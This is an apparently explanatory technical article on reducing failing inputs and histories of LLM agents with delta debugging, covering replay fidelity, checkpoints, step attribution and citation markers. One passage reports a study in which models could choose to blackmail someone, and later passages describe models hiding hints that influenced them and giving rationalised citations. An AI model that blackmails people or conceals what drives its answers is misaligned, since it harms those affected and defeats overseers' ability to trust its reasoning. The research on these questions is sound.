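Clustering can introduce the same errors as a model judge. If a cluster mixes two kinds of failure, the search can switch from one to the other. If one kind of failure is split across several clusters, the search rejects candidates that still cause it. For the rover, one clustering method split failures into three groups although their positions varied by only about 5 cm. Valle and colleagues therefore switched to another method, which put them in a single group.

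They also developed a version that uses less computation. It first runs each candidate once. If the run produces the target failure with typical measurements, the search provisionally keeps the candidate and continues. Otherwise, it runs the candidate 30 times. If the candidate doesn't pass both tests, the search goes back through earlier candidates until it reaches one that does. The final candidate also needs a full validation. A third version first looks for calm moments to start the test, such as when all the elevators are standing still.

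### Elevators, a rover and a robot arm

Valle and colleagues tested these methods on three systems. One was an industrial program that uses a randomized search to assign elevators to passengers. Each test covered a full day with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers. Another was a simulated rover that had to stay on a track, with randomness from the simulator, the image processing and the communication between components.

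The third system is closest to a language-model agent. It is a simulated robot controlled by GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. GR00T generates its movements from random noise, so it can act differently in the same situation. Of its five tasks, one allowed 80 actions, one allowed 120, and three allowed 720 each. Those three were putting two objects in a basket, putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door, and turning on a stove and placing a coffee pot on it.

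The lower-compute version usually took less time than the basic one. The difference was statistically significant in two of the six elevator tests, one of the three rover tests and all three long robot tasks. Its reduced inputs were about as good as the basic version's, or better. Starting at calm moments made one robot task faster and one elevator test slower.

The table shows results for the third version with different numbers of runs per validation. The failure rate is the share of runs in which the reduced input produced the target failure. All figures are averages over five reductions.

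| Test | Time with 10 runs | Time with 30 runs | Failure rate with 10 runs | Failure rate with 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators, sixth test | 42 minutes | 1.7 hours | 90% | 95% |
| Rover, second track | 2.0 hours | 3.3 hours | 56% | 100% |
| Robot, basket | 2.7 minutes | 5.8 minutes | 98% | 97% |
| Robot, microwave | 2.3 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 100% | 99% |
| Robot, stove | 3.8 minutes | 10.2 minutes | 78% | 75% |

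The number of runs made a statistically significant difference to the failure rate only on the rover's second track. Using 40 runs took the longest in every test and brought no consistent benefit. Thirty runs are therefore a cautious choice, though ten may be enough for a failure that occurs nearly every time.

With 30 runs, the elevator inputs became 83–96% shorter, measured by the time until the failure, and the rover inputs 60–84% shorter. All three long robot tasks became 93% shorter in every reduction, because the search reached its minimum of about 50 of the 720 actions. No candidate failed a full validation, so these tasks hardly tested the method's ability to reject a bad reduction. Slippage is also possible, because the oracle reports a failure if the robot doesn't finish within a set number of actions, and a robot with far fewer actions might run out of time. The clusters can reveal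 this only if their measurements distinguish running out of time from other failures, such as dropping the mug.

Valle and colleagues do not claim that their results are 1-minimal. Their search moves only the starting point, so it always keeps an unbroken stretch that ends at the failure. On the office agent, it would keep elements 3 to 8, including four that have no effect. Ten reductions of the same rover test also ended with ten different lengths, whichever version they used.

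A developer could combine this validation with ddmin, but triggering it whenever a candidate doesn't fail would save few runs. In the office case, 12 of the 16 candidates don't fail, so this would take about 470 runs, including the rollbacks, compared with 480 for validating every candidate. Rejecting a candidate after one run without the failure, and giving only the four failing ones another 29 runs, would take 132. This works if the failure occurs almost every time, but if it occurs in 60% of runs, a single run would wrongly reject 40% of the candidates that can still cause it.

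### Why a reduced input may fail more reliably

Surprisingly, the reduced inputs generally produced the target failure more often than the originals. Valle and colleagues suggest that random differences have more time to build up in a longer test. A rover that starts just before a difficult bend has less time to drift away from the path that leads to the failure. The acceptance rule also favors this result, because it rejects candidates that fail much less often but accepts any that fail more often.

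Groce and Holmes often found that reduced tests failed far less frequently than the originals. Reduction can lower the failure rate because a candidate that rarely fails may happen to fail when tested, and so be kept. It can also raise the rate by removing elements that interfere with the failure, such as a long and distracting document.

After the search, a developer can find out which has happened by running the full and reduced inputs the same number of times. If the failure rate has risen from 60% to 95%, the reduced input makes a better regression test than the original. But its failure rate no longer indicates how often users will encounter the problem, so the developer should record both rates.

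## Re-running a multi-step agent after a removal

In the office example so far, all eight pieces of text were in the input from the start. Most agents collect much of their text while they work, and what they read early on affects what they look for next. Suppose the office agent receives only the request and has to find everything else itself. It takes ten steps:

1. list the files in the shared folder
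2. read the style guide
3. read the handbook page with the rule that reports go to the address in the distribution memo
4. read the travel policy
5. search the mailbox for the distribution memo
6. read the memo, which gives the old firm's address
7. check the calendar for the filing deadline
8. export the report as a PDF
9. write a draft email to the old firm, with the PDF attached
10. send the draft

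Without the handbook page, the agent would have no reason to search for the memo. It would probably look up the bookkeepers in the directory at step 5, and the recorded search results would then belong to a call it never made. This problem doesn't arise with a single prompt, where the model answers only once.

### Three ways to test a removal

A developer can test the agent in three ways: run it again from the start; freeze the history and check only the next action; or restore a checkpoint, change one part, and let the agent continue. The table gives the result of each procedure when the developer removes the memo.

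| Procedure | Question it answers | Result without the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the memo from the mailbox and rerun from the start | Would the agent have failed if the memo had never existed? | No failure: the agent uses the directory |
| Freeze the history before step 9, cut out the memo and test the next action | Does this history lead the agent to write to the old firm next? | No failure: the agent opens the memo again |
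| Restore the checkpoint before step 10, cut the memo from the history and continue | Does the memo still matter at this point? | Failure: the draft already has the old address |

All three results are correct, but they are answers to different questions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) explain the difference in causal terms in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Editing the history while the files and databases stay fixed measures only the direct effect of what the agent sees. The total effect includes whatever the memo led the agent to change, so measuring it requires going back to before the agent read the memo. They also warn that a corrected history may not match a damaged environment. In the third row, for example, the draft has the old firm's address, but the history no longer shows where the agent got it.

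Rerunning the agent from the start usually tests what a developer cares about, but it uses the most tokens. Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, cite average run lengths of 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens, depending on the coding agent. At the upper end, 16 oracle calls of five runs each would use nearly 100 million tokens. This method also works only for removing elements that exist before the run begins. Deleting the result of step 6, for example, achieves nothing if the agent can read the memo again.

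Testing only the next action takes one model call per run and executes no tools, so it can't send any mail. But it misses mistakes the agent makes in later steps. In the second row, the agent has only postponed its mistake and would probably write to the old firm one step later.

A checkpoint lets the agent finish the task without repeating the early steps. With Hutter and Pradel's debugger, a developer can do something similar manually by pausing a coding agent, editing a prompt or tool call, and letting the agent continue.

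Some tools reuse recorded tool responses instead of restoring the environment. *AgentCheck* (2026) stores each response under the tool's name, its arguments and the number of the call. It then changes one response and reruns the agent with the others from the cache. This works only if the agent makes the same calls as before, because a new call has no stored response, and removing an element often causes new calls. A cache that used call order alone would be worse, since the agent might look up an address in the directory and receive the memo.

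### What a restoration must include

Every candidate must start from the same state, including files, databases, the clock, login sessions and any source of random numbers. If the outbox still contains the previous candidate's mail to the old firm, an oracle that checks the outbox will report a failure every time, and ddmin will remove almost everything. If the restored mailbox lacks the memo, no candidate will fail, and ddmin will remove nothing.

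These errors can be silent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for testing agents. AppWorld ignored the files and kept using the databases it had in memory, without raising an error. They noticed only because they compared the restored data with the original.

Their main experiment shows that even a perfect copy of the saved data may not reproduce the original continuation. They used AgentCE-Bench, a test environment whose tools can fail at random, and followed a fixed script of actions with no model. From each of 24 saved states, they compared the original continuation with one from a restored copy. The copies were identical to the saved states, but the continuations differed in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved data did not include the position in the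 random number sequence, so different tool calls failed after the restoration.

Comparing restored copies with each other would not have revealed this error, because all five copies of each state started from the same wrong position and therefore agreed in all 24 cases. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position as well, every continuation matched the original. Replaying the recorded steps from the start with the same seed also worked in all 24 cases.

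The final grade never changed, because the script retried each failed call until it succeeded. A model might instead give up or try another tool. Before a reduction, a developer should therefore continue from the checkpoint without changing anything and compare both the tool calls and the outcome with those of the original run.

Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, rebuilt earlier states by repeating recorded clicks in a new browser session. The web pages had different element identifiers and timestamps, and loaded in a different order. The researchers needed more than 60 rules to remove these differences before they could match each recorded click to the right button.

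The model may also respond differently to the same request. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four responses they could compare matched the original. On a model they served themselves, all 34 calls matched. With a hosted model, a developer usually has to compare how often the failure occurs over several runs.

### How many recorded failures replay correctly

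Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested restoration on all 71 failures in a set of 147 older AppWorld runs by a GPT-4o agent. They re-executed the recorded code without calling a model, replaying each failed run twice under each of two settings, for 284 replays in total. One setting used the seed and time limit that the original runs had declared. The other also reset the random number generator before every step.

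They compared each replay's printed output, database changes, and AppWorld grade with the original's. A run counted as a match only if both replays matched.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Output, databases and grade | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Databases and grade | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Grade only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Resetting the generator added 26 matches under the strictest check, but only four when the comparison ignored printed output. Most mismatches came from login tokens, whose expiry times AppWorld chooses at random. These random times changed the printed text but usually not the databases. The difference is harmless when the replay follows fixed code, but a live model would receive the new text and could change its actions in response. One run did not finish within the time limit, so its final state is unknown.

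A developer who uses only runs that replay exactly will have an unrepresentative sample. With the declared settings, only 4 of the 24 runs with at least 20 steps matched under the strictest check. All 41 runs with at most one login matched, but only 1 of the 30 runs with two or more logins did.

The loosest check, by contrast, missed differences in four runs, which received the right grade although their databases, including the contents of text messages, differed from the original. Even the strictest check missed some differences. One run with 20 logins passed it under both settings, and its databases were identical at the end. Liu and Lu then added the same request for a password reset code to both versions. The responses matched, but the databases no longer did, because the two versions had reached different points in the sequence of random numbers.

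Liu and Lu also found that this run's 20 logins produced 20 different tokens with the declared settings, but all produced the same token when the generator was reset before every step. They added a short program that logged out of the latest session and then used the first token to create a playlist. This worked with the declared settings. With the resets, logging out had also cancelled the first token, so AppWorld refused the request. The problem had not shown up in the databases because AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens elsewhere.

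Such a difference affects a reduction if a later step depends on it. A candidate might avoid the target failure only because its login no longer works. If the oracle marks login errors as unresolved, ddmin will still reject the candidate, but the developer will see that the restoration needs fixing.

### Repeating a decision without changing the input

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses checkpoints to find the step where a run went wrong. The method keeps the steps before step k unchanged, has the same model choose step k again, and lets the agent continue. Repeating this many times gives the failure rate after a fresh decision at step k. The effect of the step is the difference between this rate and the original outcome.

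Suppose the office agent searches for the memo at step 5 in 60% of runs and goes to the directory in the other 40%. Once it has searched for the memo, it always writes to the old firm. If we take a failed run and re-run the agent from step 5, the failure rate falls from 100% to 60%. Re-running it from step 1 has the same effect, even though listing the files has nothing to do with the mistake, because the agent also decides again at step 5. If we re-run it from step 6 or later, the failure rate stays at 100%.

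Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the office run, this is step 5, the last point at which trying again could still have prevented the failure.

Testing steps separately doesn't work well if two bad decisions cause the failure only together. Shah's second method divides the responsibility using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. In one of Shah's artificial tests, two such steps each go wrong 30% of the time. The failure rate is 9% if both steps make fresh decisions, 30% if one keeps its original bad decision, and 100% if both do. Keeping one step's bad decision therefore adds 21 percentage points if the other step makes a fresh decision and 70 if the other step also keeps its bad one, an average of 45.5. The method's estimates were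 44 and 45 points for these two steps, and about zero for a third step that had no effect.

Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with known answers and excluded real tools with side effects. Shah recommends measuring how often a replay produces the same actions as the original run but, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, doesn't report that rate.

Shah's method and ddmin suit different failures. If the office agent always searched for the memo, a fresh decision at any step would change nothing, so Shah's method would find no cause. ddmin works best on this kind of repeatable failure because it changes what the agent reads. When the outcome varies, Shah's method can show which decision to investigate, and ddmin can then reduce the history before that decision.

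### Separating a change from a second attempt

An agent that continues from a checkpoint gets a second attempt, and may succeed even if nothing has changed. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure this with a placebo. Their benchmark asks a model to repair another agent's failed run by replacing one action. The score is

success rate after the replacement − success rate after repeating the original action at the same step.

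Both rates come from five continuations by the same agent. The environment simulates the back office of an online shop, and the benchmark restores it by re-running all the earlier actions. The benchmark applies a replacement only if every tool response exactly matches the recorded one.

Canale and Soulis first removed runs with unstable outcomes. They repeated the original action before the first irreversible step, such as a refund, and kept failures that turned into successes at most 20% of the time. This left 62 failures. They still needed the placebo, because the agent succeeded in 27.7% of continuations when they repeated the original action at a randomly chosen step. After they subtracted the success rate of a second set of placebo runs, the effect was −0.6 percentage points, practically zero. The best of the 13 models they tested, Grok 4.7, had an effect of 51.3 points.

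The chance of recovery can also depend on the step. In one 44-step run, the agent repeated its original action as a placebo and succeeded in none of five continuations from step 34, three of five from step 42, and one of five from step 43. When one model proposed a different refund at step 42 as a repair, the agent failed all five times, which was worse than with the placebo.

A developer who reduces from a checkpoint should also measure how often the failure occurs when the history from that checkpoint is unchanged. Suppose the failure is absent in three of five continuations after a message is removed. If it is also absent in three of five with the unchanged history, there is little evidence that the message matters. If the failure is unreliable with the unchanged history, the developer should move to another checkpoint.

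### Published reductions of agent runs

Enomoto and colleagues applied ddmin directly to the web pages that an agent reads. They wanted to know which parts of a page are essential, so they started with successful runs and looked for a small set of deletions that made the agent fail. The elements were therefore deletions, each affecting a tag, an attribute or a piece of text. The procedure had three stages:

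1. Record which parts of the page the agent says it used for an action.
2. Restore the page, delete all of those parts and let the agent continue. Go on only if it fails in two separate runs.
3. Use ddmin to find a smaller set of deletions that still leads to the same wrong action.

In the third stage, each test needed only one model call because Enomoto and colleagues had already seen the wrong action lead to failure. They used the benchmarks WorkArena, where agents carry out office tasks on live web pages, and WebLinx, which grades individual actions and doesn't require restoring the browser.

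| | WorkArena | WebLinx |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 63 of 99 | 329 of 900 |
| Steps tested | 321 | 129 |
| Steps that reached ddmin | 81 | 44 |
| Valid results | 59 | 42 |
| Average deletions before ddmin | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Average deletions after ddmin | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Model calls in all stages | 2,630 | 1,296 |
| Average input tokens per call | 71,000 | 38,000 |

In simulations with a fixed oracle, these reductions took an average of six to eight oracle calls each. The WorkArena experiment still used about 187 million input tokens because the pages were so long. Most of the results contained a single deletion, and some were hard to predict. In one task, removing the `class` attribute from a neighboring menu was enough to make the agent click the wrong control.

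The one-action oracle can miss failures because it rejects a candidate if the agent makes a different mistake that would also ruin the task. Enomoto and colleagues found that when they added parts of the page that the agent hadn't mentioned, the resulting sets of elements were less useful for predicting how well agents would perform on shortened pages.

Other systems reduce the agent's actions instead of its input. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) replays subsets of the steps in a failed coding run and keeps a few that still produce the same error. The median run shrank from 129 steps to 8. A model that read the runs instead was less dependable, naming the faulty step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time. The remaining steps show which actions broke the program, but not why the agent took them.

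*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) removes unnecessary code from successful runs. It deletes groups of edits and checks that the program still passes its tests, without running the agent again. In one repair to the Linux kernel, only 3 of the 21 changed lines were necessary. TRIM first tries to remove everything the agent changed between two test runs, then moves on to files and single edits. This took about half as many checks as ordinary delta debugging.

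### Reducing the ten-step run

The same approach can reduce the history of the office agent. The developer freezes the history before step 9, because by step 10 the draft already contains the wrong address. The elements are steps 1 to 8, each with a tool call and its result. The target failure occurs if the agent's next action is to write a draft to the old firm.

For simplicity, suppose the agent always acts the same way on the same history. It writes the draft only if the history contains the rule (3), the memo (6) and the exported PDF (8). Without the PDF, it exports the report first. The table lists the candidates that ddmin has not tested before.

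| Current history | Blocks | New candidates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8} | 2 | {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} | None fails |
| {1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8} | 4 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8}, {3,4,5,6,7,8} | The last fails |
| {3,4,5,6,7,8} | 3 | {3,4,7,8}, {3,4,5,6} | None fails |
| {3,4,5,6,7,8} | 6 | {3}, {4}, {5}, {6}, {7}, {8}, {4,5,6,7,8}, {3,5,6,7,8} | The last fails |
| {3,5,6,7,8} | 5 | {3,6,7,8} | It fails |
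| {3,6,7,8} | 4 | {6,7,8}, {3,7,8}, {3,6,8} | The last fails |
| {3,6,8} | 3 | {6,8}, {3,8}, {3,6} | None fails, so ddmin stops |

This takes 24 oracle calls, or 120 model calls with five runs per verdict. The PDF stays in the result even though it is unrelated to the address, because the oracle checks only one action.

The developer can avoid this by letting the agent continue until it writes a draft. The tools must then hide everything that ddmin has cut from the history. The failure now needs only steps 3 and 6, as in the original office example, so ddmin takes 16 oracle calls. But each run is longer and needs a restored environment.

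The developer still needs to check either result by running the whole task from the start. The first version keeps the handbook page and the memo but removes all the other documents. A second version also removes the handbook page, and a third removes the memo instead. At about ten model calls per run, 20 runs of each version take 600 calls, five times as many as the search with one-action tests, so it makes sense to search with a frozen history and leave the full runs for the end.

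For a much longer history, predicting which steps matter before running anything may help. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) trained a small predictor on the results of removing single events and replaying the rest. On unfamiliar kinds of runs, it found 93% of the five most influential events without any new replays. A method that did replay events found 91%, using an average of 11.8 replays per run. A developer could use such predictions to decide which elements ddmin tries to remove first. The predictions would not justify discarding elements untested, because Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* that replaying single events misses repairs that require several changes together.

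## Debugging long prompts through the passages a model cites

In a prompt of several hundred passages, ddmin uses most of its calls to test text unrelated to the failure. A developer can shorten the search by having the model cite passages as it reasons, then searching only those. In *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026) developed this method at Amazon Web Services and applied it to a system that audits contracts, where it reduced the passages to search from 502 to 21.

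### How the markers work

The method has five steps:

1. Divide the input into sentences or paragraphs and wrap each one in a tag with a unique identifier. Zhu and colleagues call these tags semantic markers.
2. Tell the model to quote the relevant passages, with their identifiers, before it answers.
3. Collect the identifiers from the response.
4. Decide whether the answer is wrong.
5. Search the cited passages for a small set that still leads to the wrong answer.

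Each identifier is a hash, a short code computed from the text of the passage. A program can check the model's quotation by hashing it and comparing the result with the identifier.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the method with a service that answers questions about AWS documentation. A user asks whether a function on Lambda, which runs customers' code, must belong to the same account as the registry that stores its container image. The right answer is no, but the prompt includes an outdated sentence that requires the same account. The model answers yes and cites five passages.

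Zhu and colleagues test some of these five without changing the prompt. They write the start of the model's response themselves, including only the chosen citations, and the model continues from there. This technique is called prefilling.

| Citations in the response | Answer |
|---|---|
| All five | Yes (wrong) |
| The first three | Yes (wrong) |
| The first two | No (right) |
| Only the third | Yes (wrong) |

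The third passage is the outdated sentence. The search is adapted from ND3MIN, the version of ddmin for random programs, and it accepts a candidate if more than K of N runs fail. Zhu and colleagues don't report the values of K and N they used.

### Checking the citations

Zhu and colleagues checked the citations on FamilyTree, a benchmark they generated from an invented family. The text lists who is whose parent and who is married to whom, and defines other relations such as cousin. Answering a question can take up to five of these links. Eleven models answered each of 12 questions ten times, giving 1,320 responses.

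In the first check, 97.5–100% of quotations matched the passages their identifiers referred to, depending on the model, with small differences in wording allowed. Most of the differences were in definitions, where a model left out the term at the start and quoted the rest. Models can therefore copy identifiers reliably, but the cited passage may have had no effect on the answer.

The second check addressed this by removing passages and asking again. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

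| Text in the prompt | Correct answers | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% for nine models | Llama 4 Scout 88.3%, Nova Lite 71.7% |
| Everything except the cited passages | 0–5% for ten models | Llama 4 Maverick 23.3% |
| Only the cited passages | 100% for all 11 | None |
| The cited passages and a random half of the rest | 93–100% for ten models | Nova Lite 88.1% |
| Nothing | 0% for all 11 | None |

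Llama 4 Maverick did better than the others without the cited passages because it sometimes found a longer route through the family tree.

The cited passages were enough for a correct answer, and without them the models almost always failed. This is good evidence that the citations identify the text the models needed, but FamilyTree is a favorable test because most facts appear in only one sentence, which leaves the models few other places to find them. In an agent's prompt, an instruction about tone or an old message can influence the answer without supplying any fact that the model would cite.

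Keeping only the passages a model cites can set aside text that helped cause the wrong answer a developer is debugging. Nova Lite answered correctly 71.7% of the time with the full text and 100% with only the cited passages, so the uncited text must have contributed to its mistakes. The percentages seem to be based on about 60 runs each, which would mean 17 wrong answers with the full text and none with only the cited passages. Llama 4 Scout shows the same pattern.

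### Reducing a family tree and a contract audit

For the first reduction, Zhu and colleagues used a family tree of 42 passages, with 16 definitions and 26 relationships. They planted false relationships and asked questions that depended on them indirectly. The model cited 13 passages in its wrong answer, and the search reduced these to seven. Removing any one of the seven made the wrong answer disappear. The seven included the planted errors, but a developer would still have to work out which passages were false.

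The second reduction came from a system that AWS was developing. When a customer signs a contract, an analyst enters its terms on an internal website, which stores them in data files. The system gives a model the contract, the stored data and detailed instructions, and the model labels each term as matching, different or missing. During early tests with dummy contracts, the model kept labeling identical account numbers as different.

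The prompt had 502 marked passages, of which the model cited 21. After 28 runs, the search was down to three:

- an instruction containing the rule "12-digit account ID should strictly match"
- the part of the contract with the account number
- the same account number in the stored data

The rule did not account for hyphens, so the model treated 1111-2222-3333 and 111122223333 as different numbers. A reader needs all three passages to see the problem, because the rule is reasonable and both numbers are correct.

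"28 runs" probably means 28 candidates. At five runs per candidate, 28 individual runs would cover fewer than six candidates, and three of those would be needed just to confirm that all three remaining citations are necessary.

The developers fixed the error by changing the rule to allow for different formats and adding examples with hyphens. Zhu and colleagues also gave the full prompt, the three passages and the wrong output to Amazon Q Developer CLI, a coding agent. The agent proposed much the same correction without the examples, changing 36 of the prompt's 29,516 tokens, or 0.12%. Zhu and colleagues don't report how the agent would have done with the full prompt alone, so it is unclear how much the reduction helped.

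### Scoring passages when the failure is intermittent

Later in development, the same system sometimes extracted the wrong spending commitments from a contract and sometimes the right ones. For failures like this, Zhu and colleagues run the unchanged prompt several times and compare the citations. The suspiciousness score of a passage is

share of failing runs that cite it − share of passing runs that cite it.

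A score of +1 means that every failing run cites the passage and no passing run does. A score of −1 means the opposite, which suggests that the model fails when it overlooks the passage.

The score requires knowing which runs failed. If nobody knows the right answer, Zhu and colleagues run the prompt at least ten times, treat the most common answer as correct and count runs with any other answer as failures. In their example, the model answered the Lambda question "yes" seven times and "no" three times, so the "no" runs count as failures. All three of them cite the passage eb27a8c, as does one of the seven "yes" runs, so the passage's score is 3/3 − 1/7 = 0.86.

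But the correct answer to this question is no, so the majority vote gave every run the wrong label, which reverses the sign of every score.

| Passage | "No" runs citing it | "Yes" runs citing it | Score by majority vote | Score with the right labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eb27a8c | 3 of 3 | 1 of 7 | +0.86 | −0.86 |
| 0c4a4d9 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 7 | +0.52 | −0.52 |
| 2bf230a | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 | −1.00 | +1.00 |

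A developer who trusted the vote would rewrite passage eb27a8c, which the model cites when it is right, and make passage 2bf230a more prominent, even though the model cites it only when it is wrong. Zhu and colleagues don't comment on this.

The vote worked better for the spending commitments. Ten runs gave three different answers, and two passages stood out in the minority runs. One was an instruction to look for commitments "in the main contract or in the contract amendments", and the other was the commitment in the main contract. This contract had commitments in both places, and the instruction did not specify which took precedence. The developers knew that an amendment overrides the main contract, so they added this rule and some examples to the prompt.

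Amazon Q Developer CLI received the prompt and the five highest-scoring passages, and proposed a similar rule of 37 tokens. With this rule added, all ten new runs gave the right answer and cited the same set of passages. Before, the most common set had appeared in only six of ten runs. With only ten new runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%.

Ten runs are also a small sample for ranking passages. Suppose three of the ten runs fail, and the model cites each of 20 irrelevant passages in three runs chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them scores +1 is about 15%. The score can also miss a passage that is necessary for the failure. If every run of the office agent cites the rule about the distribution memo, the rule scores zero, even though the agent would never use the old address without it.

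### When the majority is wrong

Majority voting can't detect an error that occurs in every run. The audit system reported a difference between the account numbers every time, so a vote would have labeled this wrong answer correct and left no failing runs to compare.

Majority voting can also fail on questions where the answers vary. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave two small models 198 graduate-level science questions and sampled 64 answers to each. On 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other, a majority vote was less likely to be right than a single answer. Average accuracy still rose slightly because voting helped a lot on a few questions. Even on the questions where the first model's answers agreed most, the majority was right only 52.5% of the time.

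Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they may repeat the same mistake more often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. On all five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. On the same science questions, this probability rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. Reasoning also reduced the number of questions that the models usually got wrong, so voting did not become less useful overall. That reduction doesn't help a developer who is debugging, because they have already chosen a prompt on which the model goes wrong.

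A simple precaution is to read one response from each group before computing any scores. The commitments case had three groups, so this would have meant checking three answers against the contract. If no one can tell which answer is right, the scores still show which passages separate the groups, but not which group failed.

### What prefilling leaves in the prompt

Every citation in the family-tree result is necessary, so Zhu and colleagues describe the result as 1-minimal. But the search never removes a passage from the prompt, so the model can still read all 42 passages in every run, or all 502 in the contract case.

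Suppose the office agent's model cites the old memo but not the rule that points to it. The search starts and ends with the memo, because the rule remains in the prompt and still has its effect. The developer may then replace the memo without looking at the rule.

The search can also make the opposite mistake and mark a necessary passage as irrelevant. If it drops a citation, the model may keep using the passage without citing it, so the wrong answer persists.

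The prefilled text can also affect the answer, and can outweigh the prompt that a developer is trying to debug. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the action from the prefilled reasoning had an average probability of 60–67%, depending on how much of the reasoning was included, while the action the model had originally chosen for the prompt had 13–17%.

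Shorter insertions may do very little. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into a model's reasoning in scenarios where it could blackmail someone. Sentences written by hand or taken from other runs had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced itself at that point had a much larger effect, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Inserting a list of citations that the model would never have chosen may also have little effect, as with the handwritten sentences.

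Some models also abandon a prefill and go back to their usual answer. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless preferences, such as independent games versus blockbusters. When they prefilled Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning with arguments for the option it normally rejects, it failed to follow them 48.6% of the time. In these cases, it often didn't identify the text as someone else's when asked.

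Ignored prefills are a particular problem when the failure is consistent, because the model's usual answer is then the wrong one. Each time the model ignores the prefill and gives that answer, the oracle still detects the failure, so the search could end with one or two arbitrary citations. A developer can check for this by prefilling citations of passages that clearly have nothing to do with the question. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the prefilled citations aren't controlling the outcome.

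Scoring avoids the problem because it uses only citations from runs in which the model wrote the whole response. But it shows only that a citation and a failure tend to occur together.

### Whether stated reasoning reflects what drives the answer

All of these methods depend on the model citing what it used. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also relied on the document to produce the statement. Hashing a quotation tests neither property, because it only confirms that the passage exists and that the model copied it accurately.

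Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a model's citations change. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the four words were added to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

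The citation moved in this way for 9–15% of statements on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. All of these models are small, so the rates may not apply to current large ones.

Models can also leave out something that influenced them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that relied on a hint in the prompt mentioned it less than 20% of the time. If such a hint causes a failure, a search limited to cited passages will usually miss it.

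An unmentioned hint can keep influencing a model's answer after someone deletes it. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions for which a hint made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they found a response that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added longer and longer portions of that response's reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The more reasoning they added, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. After deleting a passage, a developer should therefore have the model reason again from the beginning, because the old reasoning may still carry the passage's influence.

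Reading a model's reasoning closely doesn't reliably show which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by letting a model continue 50 times from before and after it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first instance didn't change its chance of reaching its final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Other models that read the reasoning had only limited success in identifying the important steps. This is a reason to test passages by removing them, whether or not the model cites them.

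### Which models still accept prefilled answers

Five of the 11 models that Zhu and colleagues tested were Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that the newest models return an error if a response is prefilled. The restriction predates these models. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) lists it for Claude 4.6 and all later models, including those on AWS's own Bedrock platform.

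Other companies still allow prefilling. AWS's *Invoking Amazon Nova understanding models* explains how to prefill the first version of Nova, a family that includes three of the 11 models. According to *Assistant Message Prefilling*, Groq supports it for every text model it hosts. Huawei Cloud supports it for hosted models such as DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted prefills through OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many companies.

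Anthropic recommends system prompt instructions as a substitute for prefilling. A developer could tell the model to rely only on certain passages, but this tests both whether the model follows that instruction and whether the passages cause the failure. Claude Fable 5.2 can also think before it writes a visible response, and developers can't switch this off, so it may have chosen an answer before it writes any citations.

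### Deleting passages instead

Deletion works on any model. In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues themselves suggest removing everything the model didn't cite before the search begins, although the search they go on to describe uses prefilling. A developer can combine markers with ordinary ddmin as follows:

1. Add the markers and check that the failure still occurs, since hundreds of tags and a request for citations may change the model's behavior.
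2. Collect every passage the model cites in several failing runs.
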